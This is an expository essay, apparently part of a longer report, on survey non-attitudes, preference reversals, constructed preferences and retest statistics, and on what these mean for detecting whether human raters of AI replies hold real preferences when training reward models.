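It is hard to prove that a given voter has no opinion about electric power, so researchers asked about things on which nobody could have one. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, should be repealed. Smith reports that 33% took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real bills so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion.

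The share of people who give an opinion on the imaginary act varies with the question and the survey. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* describes a 1995 poll in which the *Washington Post* revived the act and told people that President Clinton wanted it repealed. In that poll, 43% gave an opinion, with Democrats siding with Clinton and Republicans against him. In Britain, Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that the polling company YouGov got opinions from only 18%, split evenly between keeping the act and repealing it. The polls differ in country, decade and wording, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

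In these studies, the answers of people without opinions were often related to other things about them, which would not happen if they had answered at random. Many people seem to have supported one of Schuman and Presser's bills, the Monetary Control Act, because they inferred from its name that it would curb inflation, though it dealt with bank regulation. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, likewise concluded that people in Britain worked out what an invented policy probably meant and then judged it by their party loyalties and current political debates. People were more likely to give an opinion if they called themselves interested in politics, and somewhat less likely if they knew more about it.

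This is a problem for any detector that looks only for inconsistency. Someone who always assumes that "monetary control" means lower prices will support the act every time, and the answer will fit the rest of their views. Their dislike of inflation is real, but they have no view about the act. Rewording the question is a better check than repeating it, because the answer should change once the wording suggests something else, as it did for the partisans who heard Clinton's name. (Invented items can also serve as a test of a detector, since the right result is known in advance.)

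### "No opinion" options

Surveys can reduce such answers by letting people say that they have no opinion. They can list "don't know" among the answers, or they can use a *filter question*, where the interviewer first asks whether the person has an opinion. Smith reports that Schuman and Presser found that listing "don't know" typically raised the share who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In 1978, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, asked Americans how liberal or conservative they were. When the interviewer left out the "don't know" option, 4.7% said that they didn't know, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer offered it. With a filter question, the share giving opinions on invented or obscure laws fell from about a third to about a tenth.

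Offering a "no opinion" option has the most effect on people who know least. In the survey that Zaller and Feldman used, 38% of the least informed respondents gave no opinion when the question explicitly allowed for it, compared with 4% when it did not. Among the best informed, the figures were 16% and 3%.

These results suggest that many surveys record non-attitudes as opinions because they don't offer a no-opinion option. But they do not show that everyone who takes the option lacks a view. In the 1956 survey that Converse used, interviewers recorded "no opinion" separately from "not sure, it depends". Smith calculates that 34% of the people who took neither side in 1956 were in the second category, and 41% in 1960. On power and housing in 1958, 23% of the undecided had been to college, compared with 4% of those with no opinion. In a national survey about wind energy, interviewers judged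 that 45% of "don't know" answers came from people who were torn. People also say "don't know" to keep an opinion private, to be polite, or to finish the interview faster.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued against no-opinion options in 2002, using nine experiments in three household surveys. They found that leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. It should have done so if the option mainly attracted people without opinions, because their answers would have added noise. The option was most popular among people with less education, among those putting in little effort, and late in the questionnaire. The researchers concluded that it gives people with real opinions an excuse not to work out what those opinions are.

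The two sets of findings are compatible. Offering a "no opinion" option removes many meaningless answers, as the invented laws show, but it also removes some meaningful ones. Which error matters more depends on the use. A pollster who wants a national average may prefer to keep every answer. A developer who wants to know whether one rater has a view should keep the option but treat choosing it as weak evidence that the rater has none, and should at least separate "I have no view on this" from "I see merit in both". Daniel would tick the second box if he realized he was torn, but if he had read one reply first and liked it, he might tick neither.

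### How many people have stable views

More recent work has mostly continued the argument between Converse and Achen with better data. Ansolabehere blames measurement error on vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents. In 2008, he, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued for reducing it by averaging answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, because errors on individual questions then tend to cancel. The averages were much more stable than the single answers, and with enough questions they were nearly as stable as party loyalty.

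Averages can be stable, however, even when many of the answers that go into them are not. A voter who generally favors government action may agree with seven statements out of ten, but a different seven each time. Her average is a good guide to her broad outlook, but it doesn't show that she has a view about who should run power stations. Similarly, a reward model that pools thousands of comparisons could learn a real tendency and then wrongly predict, with high confidence, a preference between two replies about which the person has no view.

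In 2019 Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney reached a conclusion closer to Converse's. Using surveys from several decades in the United States and Britain, they found stable opinions mainly among people who knew which positions usually go together on the left or the right and who agreed with their own party. They estimated that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Vague wording alone would not easily produce this pattern, because everyone in a survey answers the same questions. But people who know their party's position can easily give the same answer twice, so some of the stable minority may be remembering that position rather than reporting a view of their own.

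These figures do not apply directly to people who rate AI outputs. Most policy questions in surveys concern remote matters, whereas a rater can read both replies, which should make non-attitudes of Converse's kind less common. Being able to read the replies does less to prevent the teacher's kind of inconsistency, since a rater who has read both carefully may still judge them by whichever quality comes to mind first.

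## What choice experiments show about preferences formed while answering

Zaller and Feldman's teacher gave opposite answers a month apart, so something that happened in between might explain the change. Psychologists can produce a similar inconsistency within an hour or two by asking people about the same options in two different ways. Their experiments mostly use bets and small purchases, because these are simple and the experimenter can pay people according to their answers. Many researchers take the results as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. Others think the preferences already existed and the experiments measured them badly.

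### One pair of bets

Suppose someone can play one of two bets:

- The *safe bet* gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The *long shot* gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

A safe bet and a long shot would pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people choose the safe bet, but when they imagine owning a ticket for each bet and name the lowest price they would sell it for, they often ask more for the long shot. Someone who chooses the safe bet but prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $6 has ranked the two bets in opposite orders, which is called a preference reversal.

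Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave this pair and five others like it to 173 male undergraduates. The students picked a bet from each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then priced the bets one at a time. They priced the long shot higher 83% of the time when they had chosen the safe bet, but priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time when they had chosen the long shot. They had also rated the strength of each preference, and the ratings were as high for choices they later reversed as for the rest, so indifference is not a good explanation for the reversals.

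A simple model of mistakes does not fit the reversals. Suppose that a share p of answers come from people who truly prefer the safe bet, and that people sometimes report the wrong preference, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers then determine p(1 − p). Across three experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic got values between 0.27 and 0.32, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where it predicts that the two kinds of reversal are equally common.

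In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made every choice and named every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Eleven still reversed at least once. An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records one student's answers to a pair of bets much like the one above, with prices in points. All three times, he chose the safe bet and priced it at 400, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Anyone who had asked him only to choose between the bets, or only to price them, would have concluded that he had a settled preference, however often they asked.

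The experimenter then tried to talk the eleven students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave in only after the experimenter explained how a money pump could drain them of points. The other two refused to change their answers and insisted that they reflected how they felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later also found reversals among customers at a Las Vegas casino.

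Some economists were unconvinced. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed about a dozen ways the result could be an artifact. For example, participants might not have had enough reason to think, might have inflated their selling prices out of a habit of bargaining, or might have distrusted the experimenters for being psychologists.

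Grether and Plott recruited students from economics and political science classes, paid one group a flat fee and paid the other according to its answers. The second group priced bets through a standard procedure in which the participant names a price and then receives a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells at the offer, and otherwise plays the bet. Overstating the price can't raise the offer and may lose a good sale, so the best strategy is to name an honest price. In another experiment they avoided the language of selling. The reversals persisted and were more common with real incentives than without.

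| Experiment | Price requested | Payment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, first | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, second | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, third | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, flat fee | Selling | Imaginary | 56% | 11% |
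| Grether and Plott, incentives | Selling | Real | 70% | 13% |

### Bad measurement or no exact preference

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, usually by too little. The long shot has the bigger prize and needs the bigger adjustment, so people overprice it. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point.

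In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to check this by adding a sure amount of cash. A person who chose the safe bet but priced it at $3.80 and the long shot at $6 now chooses between each bet and $5. If her prices are accurate, she will take the long shot over the $5 and the $5 over the safe bet, which together with her original choice makes a cycle like the flat-hunter's. She overpriced the long shot if she takes the $5 over it, and underpriced the safe bet if she takes it over the $5.

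Only 10% of the classified reversals were cycles. In about two-thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, in 6% they had underpriced the safe bet, and in 18% they had done both. In nine cases out of ten, then, people's choices were consistent with one another and their prices were wrong. Because the working definition is about choices, many of these people may have a settled preference that pricing measures badly.

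This conclusion assumes that choices are the better guide. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, the long shot's largest possible win was between 1.3 and 100 times the safe bet's. This ratio affected the prices people gave but was unrelated to their choices, while the size of the possible losses affected only their choices. People did not take everything into account when answering either question, so it is hard to say that one reveals the true preference and the other distorts it. A developer can at least match the question to the use. If a system will pick between two replies on a user's behalf, the user's choices are more relevant than the scores she would give each reply.

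Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, offer a different explanation: people often have no exact value for a bet. They can rule out prices that are obviously too high or too low, but are unsure about the range in between and have to pick a price from it.

In the experiment, the safe bet was a 70% chance of 24 Australian dollars, and the long shot was a 25% chance of A$80. Nobody should value the safe bet at more than A$24, but the long shot could be worth anything up to A$80. Someone who is unsure about both therefore has a wider range of prices to choose from for the long shot, including higher ones.

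Butler and Loomes also asked people what chance of winning A$160 would be just as good as each bet. A 25% chance of A$160 is better than a 25% chance of A$80, so the answer for the long shot has to be below 25%. For the safe bet, it could be anything up to 70%. On this scale the safe bet has more room for a high value, so the reversals should run the other way. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) report in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* that they did, with most people who were inconsistent choosing the long shot but giving the safe bet the higher value.

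The switch in direction could also occur because people give extra weight to whatever the answer is measured in (money when they name a price, chances when they name a chance). But Butler and Loomes also recorded the range over which people said they were not sure. This range was wider for the long shot when people answered in money and wider for the safe bet when they answered in chances, as Butler and Loomes's explanation requires.

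There is other evidence that these ranges are real. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, had people compare lotteries with a list of sure amounts and mark where they were unsure. Someone might be sure that she prefers a lottery to £23, sure that she prefers £27 to the lottery, and unsure in between. The ranges did not shrink or grow systematically with repetition, and they were related to how much people's prices varied. On the other hand, they had little to do with two other well-known departures from standard theory, so imprecision probably doesn't explain every anomaly. (The study did not test reversals.)

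The two explanations have different consequences for a detector. If people overprice long shots, a developer can correct the error by asking them to choose between the bet and cash. If people are imprecise, then someone who can't say whether a bet is worth A$15 or A$25 has an undefined preference between the bet and A$20, and a better instrument won't find one. She may still be quite sure the bet is worth more than A$2. Both explanations may be true of the same person, who might have only a vague idea of what a long shot is worth and also name a price near the top of her range because the prize is large.

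### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Irrelevant things can influence the answer when the range is vague. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

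The digits have nothing to do with the products, but students with high numbers offered much more. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which of the two they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them.

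Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. For example, a student's range might be $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. Her digits are 25, and she happens to say yes to the average bottle at $25. To stay consistent, she must then value the rare bottle at more than $25. Her later answers follow sensibly from a first answer that was close to arbitrary.

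Their next experiment used an unpleasant noise, so that people would know exactly what they were pricing. Everyone heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream over headphones. One group then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and another whether they would for 50 cents. Over the next nine rounds, participants named the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60 cents. Both groups asked for more for longer noises, in much the same proportions, and the gap between them did not close.

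A further experiment shows how strongly the first answer constrains later ones. People who priced a ten-minute noise first asked for $5.16, while those who had already priced two shorter noises asked for $7.15. People who priced a 100-second noise first asked for $3.78, while those who had already priced two longer ones asked for $2.01. Participants adjusted their later prices sensibly, but relative to the first price they had given.

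A model trained on one of these participants could probably predict the next price fairly accurately, but that would not show that the person had a price in mind before the experiment. Ariely and colleagues make the same point about transitivity, which a person can satisfy just by remembering earlier choices and sticking to them. So consistency alone is not evidence of a prior preference. The experimenter can detect the arbitrary part only by comparing people who started from different numbers.

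Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects this large. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects of arbitrary numbers on the prices of ordinary goods, and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. So we can't assume that any arbitrary number will triple what people will pay. But even a small effect shows that orderly answers can start from something irrelevant.

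### Choices people did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants spotted only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was no higher than 26% even counting people who said later that something had seemed odd. Many participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some of the reasons could only apply to the wrong face. One man said he liked the earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

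Like the experiment with identical stockings, choice blindness is good evidence against relying on people's explanations. It is much weaker evidence that people had no preference. A participant may have preferred the first face and then forgotten which card he pointed to, or he may have trusted the experimenter, or been too polite to object. The swap tests whether he keeps track of his choice, and somebody can have a steady taste in faces without doing that. (Researchers have since tried similar swaps on people who rate AI outputs.)

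In 2014 Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people the original pair again and found that they had become more likely to choose the face they had been given in place of their choice. Some of their preferences were evidently weak enough for a false belief about an earlier choice to change them. This does not show that those people had no preference to begin with. It also creates a problem for using swaps to detect whether a preference exists, because a swap can change the preference it is supposed to measure.

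### The case that preferences come first

Although Plott had failed to make preference reversal go away, in 1996 he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have coherent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. People facing an unfamiliar task respond impulsively at first, and their answers can look random or inconsistent. With experience, their answers come to reflect what they want. On this view the early inconsistencies are mistakes, and the preference is unknown, even to the person, rather than undefined, much as Lawlor thinks Katherine's may be.

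If Plott is right, anomalies should fade in markets, where people make similar decisions repeatedly and lose money when they get them wrong. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people who reversed their preferences, taking a little of their money each time, and the reversals soon became rare. Collins and James (2015) credit James Cox and David Grether with using auctions to make reversals less frequent in 1996. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that repeated markets narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices without removing preference reversals.

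Even when an anomaly fades, the market may not have helped people discover their preferences. Cox and Grether's bidders adjusted their bids toward the market price, so they may have become consistent by copying one another. Ariely and colleagues tested this with the unpleasant noise. Groups of six to eight people competed to be paid for listening to it, after considering an arbitrary payment of either 10 cents or a dollar. Bids moved closer together within each group, but not between groups that had started from different amounts. People who started at a dollar earned an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents for those who started at 10 cents.

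This suggests that convergence is a better test of Plott's hypothesis than consistency. If practice reveals an existing preference, people with different starting points should end up with similar answers, apart from real differences in taste. In the auctions they did not, though nine rounds with an artificial product is not much experience. Someone who has bought coffee every morning for ten years may have discovered a good deal about what she likes.

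Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor who had published well-known studies of how context changes choices, argued in 2008 that researchers had concentrated on situations where constructed preferences were likely to appear and had neglected what he called *inherent preferences*. These are dispositions to like or dislike something that a person has before encountering it, and they do not depend on how the options are described. A shopper may choose a medium pillow only because it comes between soft and firm, but how well he sleeps on it does not depend on which other pillows were offered. Similarly, a person may have been disposed to love a new kind of phone years before anyone invented it.

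Simonson is surely right that some likes and dislikes do not depend on the question. His account is hard to test, however, because if someone comes to like a thing, one can always say they were disposed to like it all along. People can also be unsure whether they enjoy an experience at all. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2006), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked some students whether they would pay to hear a professor read poetry, and asked others whether they would listen if he paid them. Both groups then gave orderly answers, but the first offered to pay more for longer readings, as if they were a treat, while the second demanded more pay for them, as if they were a chore.

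An inherent preference also differs somewhat from the kind a detector looks for. The shopper who has never tried a medium pillow may have no settled view about it today, even if one night's sleep on it would show whether it suits him. A developer who wants to know what the shopper would choose now should treat his preference as undefined, while one who wants to know what would suit him should let him try the pillow.

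### Where construction is strongest

People are most likely to form preferences while answering when the options are unfamiliar. In 1998 Eloise Coupey, Julie Irwin and John Payne compared two ways of asking about consumer products, having people choose between two products and having them adjust one until it matched the other. The two methods gave more inconsistent answers for kinds of product that people did not know well. Someone who has not already formed a view must work one out on the spot instead of recalling it. Knowing a product does not guarantee having a settled preference, though, since the business students knew what wine and chocolates were.

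Conflict between attributes also matters. In *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, Butler and Loomes describe comparisons that began with one lottery better than the other in every respect. Almost everyone said they definitely preferred the better one. The experimenters then made it gradually worse until people had to trade a bigger prize against a better chance of winning something, a choice that can leave them unsure. Ruth and Daniel face a similar trade-off when one reply is more direct and the other more careful. If one reply had been rude and wrong as well as vague, Daniel would probably have picked the other in either order.

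Finally, people sometimes have to express a judgment in units they don't normally use. Few people know what a minute of unpleasant noise is worth in cents. In one of the noise experiments, social security digits changed the prices people asked for, but had no detectable effect when the same people ranked the noise against annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They had a fairly steady idea of how bad the noise was, but converted it into money arbitrarily.

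Scoring one option at a time can cause a similar difficulty. Ariely and colleagues recount a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first more highly, presumably because they couldn't tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw the two side by side preferred the second. A rater scoring a single chatbot reply out of 100 faces much the same problem. If her scores conflict with her choices, she may still have a settled preference between the replies but not know what a score of 70 means.

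## What repeated answers can and cannot separate

Suppose 200 people read the two replies about the care home, and 100 choose each. This would happen if half shared Ruth's view and half held the opposite view just as firmly. Roughly the same split would occur if all 200 tossed a coin. Asking everyone a second time separates these cases, because all 200 would repeat their answers if they held firm views, but only about 100 would if they tossed a coin again.

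Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, show how much two answers from each member can reveal about a group. If many coins are each flipped twice, and a quarter land heads both times, a quarter tails both times and half one of each, almost every coin must be close to fair. A mixture of coins biased in opposite directions could also average 50% heads, but it would produce more matching pairs. By themselves, one coin's two flips reveal very little about that coin's bias.

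Agreement usually falls between these extremes. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) puts average consistency in repeated choices between risky options at about 75–85%.

### Two answers, then three

Suppose 80% of people give the same answer twice. Perhaps 60% have firm views and 40% toss a coin, as in Converse's model of voters. Everyone with a firm view repeats it, and so do half of the coin-tossers:

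0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80

Or perhaps everyone has a firm view but sometimes reports the wrong one, by misreading a reply or clicking the wrong button. If this happens with probability e, two answers match when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80

The solution is an error rate of e ≈ 11.3%. So the same retest agreement fits both a public in which 80 of 200 people have no view and a public in which everyone has one.

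A third answer does not help if the two options are equally popular. Three answers form three pairs: first and second, first and third, second and third. If someone gives the same answer every time, all three pairs match. Otherwise two answers match and the other differs, so exactly one pair matches. Let a be the share of all pairs that match, and u the share of people who are unanimous. Then:

3a = 3u + (1 − u), so u = (3a − 1) / 2

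When a is 0.80, u has to be 0.70, whatever the reason for the inconsistency. Both accounts predict 140 unanimous people, 70 for each reply, and 60 who split two to one. (If one reply is more popular, the accounts differ slightly. When A gets 65% of all answers, for example, they predict that about 100 and 97 people will choose A three times.)

### Four answers

With four answers, the two accounts predict clearly different rates of even splits. A coin-tosser is equally likely to produce any of 16 sequences, 6 of which contain two As and two Bs. If 40% of people are coin-tossers, 0.40 × 6/16 = 15% of people should split evenly. If everyone has a firm view, an even split requires exactly two errors, which has a probability of 6e²(1 − e)², or 6%.

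| Expected number out of 200 | Same answer four times | Three to one | Two to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% firm, 40% tossing coins | 130 | 40 | 30 |
| Everyone firm, 11.3% errors | 124 | 64 | 12 |

With 200 people, the numbers in the last column would typically vary by three to five by chance, so a sample of that size is usually enough to tell these two accounts apart. With 50 people, the expected numbers are 7.5 and 3, and chance variation could easily hide the difference.

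These two accounts are also the extremes. Any other population with 80% agreement should produce between 12 and 30 even splits, provided each person's answers are independent and their chance of choosing A stays the same.

Knowing which account fits the group still doesn't identify the people who lack a view. Under the first account, someone who splits three to one is certainly a coin-tosser, while under the second, that person almost certainly has a firm view and slipped once. Even if the first account is right, about 10 of the 80 coin-tossers will give the same answer four times and look just like Ruth.

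### Where to draw the line

People may vary smoothly, from those who always choose the same reply to those who choose each half the time, rather than fall into two groups. One such spread (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/3) gives 80% agreement and about 22 even splits. A population in which 27% choose between the replies at random with equal probability, and the rest have firm views and a 4.8% error rate, gives the same results. The two populations would produce the same numbers in every column of the table, although only the second contains a distinct group without a view.

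Adding more people would not be enough to determine how p, a person's chance of choosing A, is spread across the population. Tian and colleagues prove that t answers per person reveal only the first t moments of this spread, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵗ. Different spreads can share all of these moments. With enough people, the error in the estimated spread can shrink in proportion to 1/t, but no method can do better in general.

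If the smooth spread is right, the share of people with an undefined preference depends on the threshold the developer chooses, and the answers provide no basis for choosing one. The share is about 10% with a threshold of 60%, about 25% with the working definition's example threshold of 75%, and about 47% with a threshold of 90%.

A small retest of people who rate chatbot replies suggests that stability comes in degrees. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to queries they had made in the past, and ten of them repeated 75 judgments three days later. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then built and tested their reward model on only the "much better" judgments, 291 of 821. This cutoff is defensible, even though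 about a quarter of the retested "much better" judgments changed and more than half of the "slightly better" ones stayed the same.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculations assume that a person's answers are independent, so one slip or coin toss doesn't affect the next. If something pushes every answer the same way, people without a view appear to have a firm one, as Daniel does when A always comes first. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated judgments by language models, shows that when the repeats are perfectly correlated, the error rates can't be estimated from any number of them.

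Answers can also depend on each other in the opposite direction. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, report that 71% of participants in one experiment gave different answers to a question repeated several times in a row, even though the experimenters had told them about the repetition. They did this almost entirely on questions where neither option was clearly better. Some may have deliberately spread their choices. If 20% of people alternate between A and B and everyone else is firm, 80% will give the same answer twice in a row, but 40 people out of 200 will each split their answers evenly between A and B, more than either account allows.

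The second assumption is that nobody changes their mind. Someone who chooses A twice, thinks again and then chooses B twice has had a clear view throughout, yet counts as an even split. The order of the answers helps distinguish this person from someone tossing a coin, whose even splits would be AABB or BBAA only a third of the time. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, repeat questions within each block of trials and again in later blocks. They treat differences within a block as error and allow for real change between blocks. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, model preferences as drifting gradually, which also makes answers close together in time more alike than independent answers would be.

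People may also learn during the experiment. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found that by the fifth time participants chose from the same menus, the vast majority made at most one choice that looked like a mistake. It recommends giving more weight to later choices, which makes sense if Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is right, but not if people are only settling into a habit.

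Finally, the calculations assume that people don't remember their earlier answers. If half of the coin-tossers in the first account remember and repeat theirs, agreement rises from 80% to 90%, and an observer would conclude that only 20% of people lack a view when the true figure is 40%. A longer gap between questions makes remembering less likely, but it also gives people more time to change their minds.

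### Four sources of variation

So far, everyone has answered one question. When many raters judge many items, a developer can also ask how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from the people. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a statistical framework for human labeling that has four sources of variation:

- *Item* variation (β) comes from the item itself, such as an ambiguous sentence that everyone finds hard to label.
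- *Person* variation (ρ) comes from a rater's general habits, such as being strict or missing sarcasm.
- *Person-by-item* variation (δ) comes from a rater's own stable reading of a particular item.
- *Momentary* variation (σ) comes from passing circumstances, such as tiredness or distraction. (This σ has nothing to do with the function in the Bradley-Terry formula.)

Ruth's view of the two replies belongs mainly under δ. If each rater judges each item only once, however, δ and σ are impossible to separate, because an unusual answer could be a considered view or a slip. Having the same rater judge the same item more than once makes it possible to estimate them separately.

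Daniel doesn't fit neatly under any of the four headings. His answers vary between occasions, so the framework would mostly count his inconsistency as momentary variation, as it would for people who were tired. Chew and colleagues describe a remark, "Oh, that's just perfect", that raters label inconsistently because they can't tell whether it is offensive, but they attribute the inconsistency to the remark. Ruth has no trouble with the pair of replies on which Daniel's answers vary. To detect his case, a model would have to let the amount of momentary variation differ for each combination of person and item. Chew and colleagues suggest that future models let it differ between people, which would be part of what is needed.

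They tested the framework on a dataset in which four people had labeled 500 items, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the same people reviewed the labels and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, though this figure is partly circular because the measure of ambiguity came from the labels themselves. But people were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on these items, with about two-thirds of the usual odds. Disagreement between people is therefore a poor predictor of whether any one of them will later reject their own label.

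Whether people stood by their labels depended much more on the person than on the item. This may not hold elsewhere, because the study included only four people. Each person also reviewed a label only once, so the study cannot separate an unstable interpretation from a lapse of attention during the review.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

Even a complete record of a person's behavior would leave the deeper problem of explaining it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who already knows what someone would do in every situation. To explain that behavior, the observer has to infer both a *reward function*, R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. The observer has to infer them at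 once, and a pair fits if p(R) gives the observed behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. More data can't help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows everything the person would do. An AI that relied on behavior alone could also do a lot of damage, because however it acted, some reward function that fits the record would make its regret at least half the worst possible.

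Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here, because three of the simplest pairs are absurd:

1. The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behavior anyway.
2. The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
3. The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly *irrational*.

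A sensible account of human preferences is probably more complicated than any of these, since it has to specify each bias and its strength. They argue for this without proving it, but they do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible account gives an opposite account that is about as simple.

They illustrate the problem with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confident manner as a sign that his cards are better. Her goals in the two cases are opposites, but her action is the same. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help in practice, but only because people already assume a good deal about how others pursue their goals.

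The absurd pair in which a person wants nothing is particularly hard for a detector to rule out. Ruth chooses A every time, under every wording, but her behavior still fits a person who has no preference and whose planner happens to output A. Daniel's choices fit at least three accounts. He may have no preference, he may prefer A but get distracted by the order, or he may want to choose whatever he reads first. If these accounts imply the same choices in every situation, observing more of his choices can't distinguish them.

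### What later work adds

Later results have mostly confirmed the limit and clarified what it takes to get around it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a proof much like the one by Saravanan and colleagues about anonymous choices, but for an archive of one person's messages. If the person would leave the same archive whichever of two things they wanted, a longer archive cannot show which one they want.

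Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies a similar argument to the comparisons that train reward models. In Xing's model, the probability that a rater chooses A is:

P(A over B) = σ(η + βΔ)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry function again. Δ is how much better A would seem after full consideration, β is how much of that difference the rater notices with limited attention, and η is a default pull toward one option, for example because it comes first. Choices reveal only the total, η + βΔ. With no default pull, a 50/50 result can mean that the replies are equally good or that one is much better and the rater didn't notice why. In the second case, repeating the question only produces more evenly split answers. Measures of how mixed the answers are, such as entropy, can't distinguish the two cases either.

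Someone can choose A more than half the time while liking B more on average, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell*. Suppose A seems better by 1 point on 60% of occasions, and B seems better by 3 points on the other 40%. The person usually chooses A, but B is better by 0.6 points on average. The usual models rule this out by assuming that the difference between the options varies symmetrically around its average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can often replace that assumption, but they have to assume that people decide faster when the difference is larger.

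Other researchers accept that some assumption is necessary and ask which ones are good enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning to act well. Knowing only that the agent improves over time generally isn't enough to infer its full preferences, but guarantees are possible if its errors follow a specific pattern in which it is less likely to choose worse options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, which may avoid the problem with simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply.

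Any such assumption will be partly wrong, so it matters how much error the method can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how far behavior can depart from several standard models before the inferred preferences become faulty. It also cites experiments in which a wrong model of behavior led to large errors about what people wanted, and a better model reduced those errors.

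### The assumptions a detector needs

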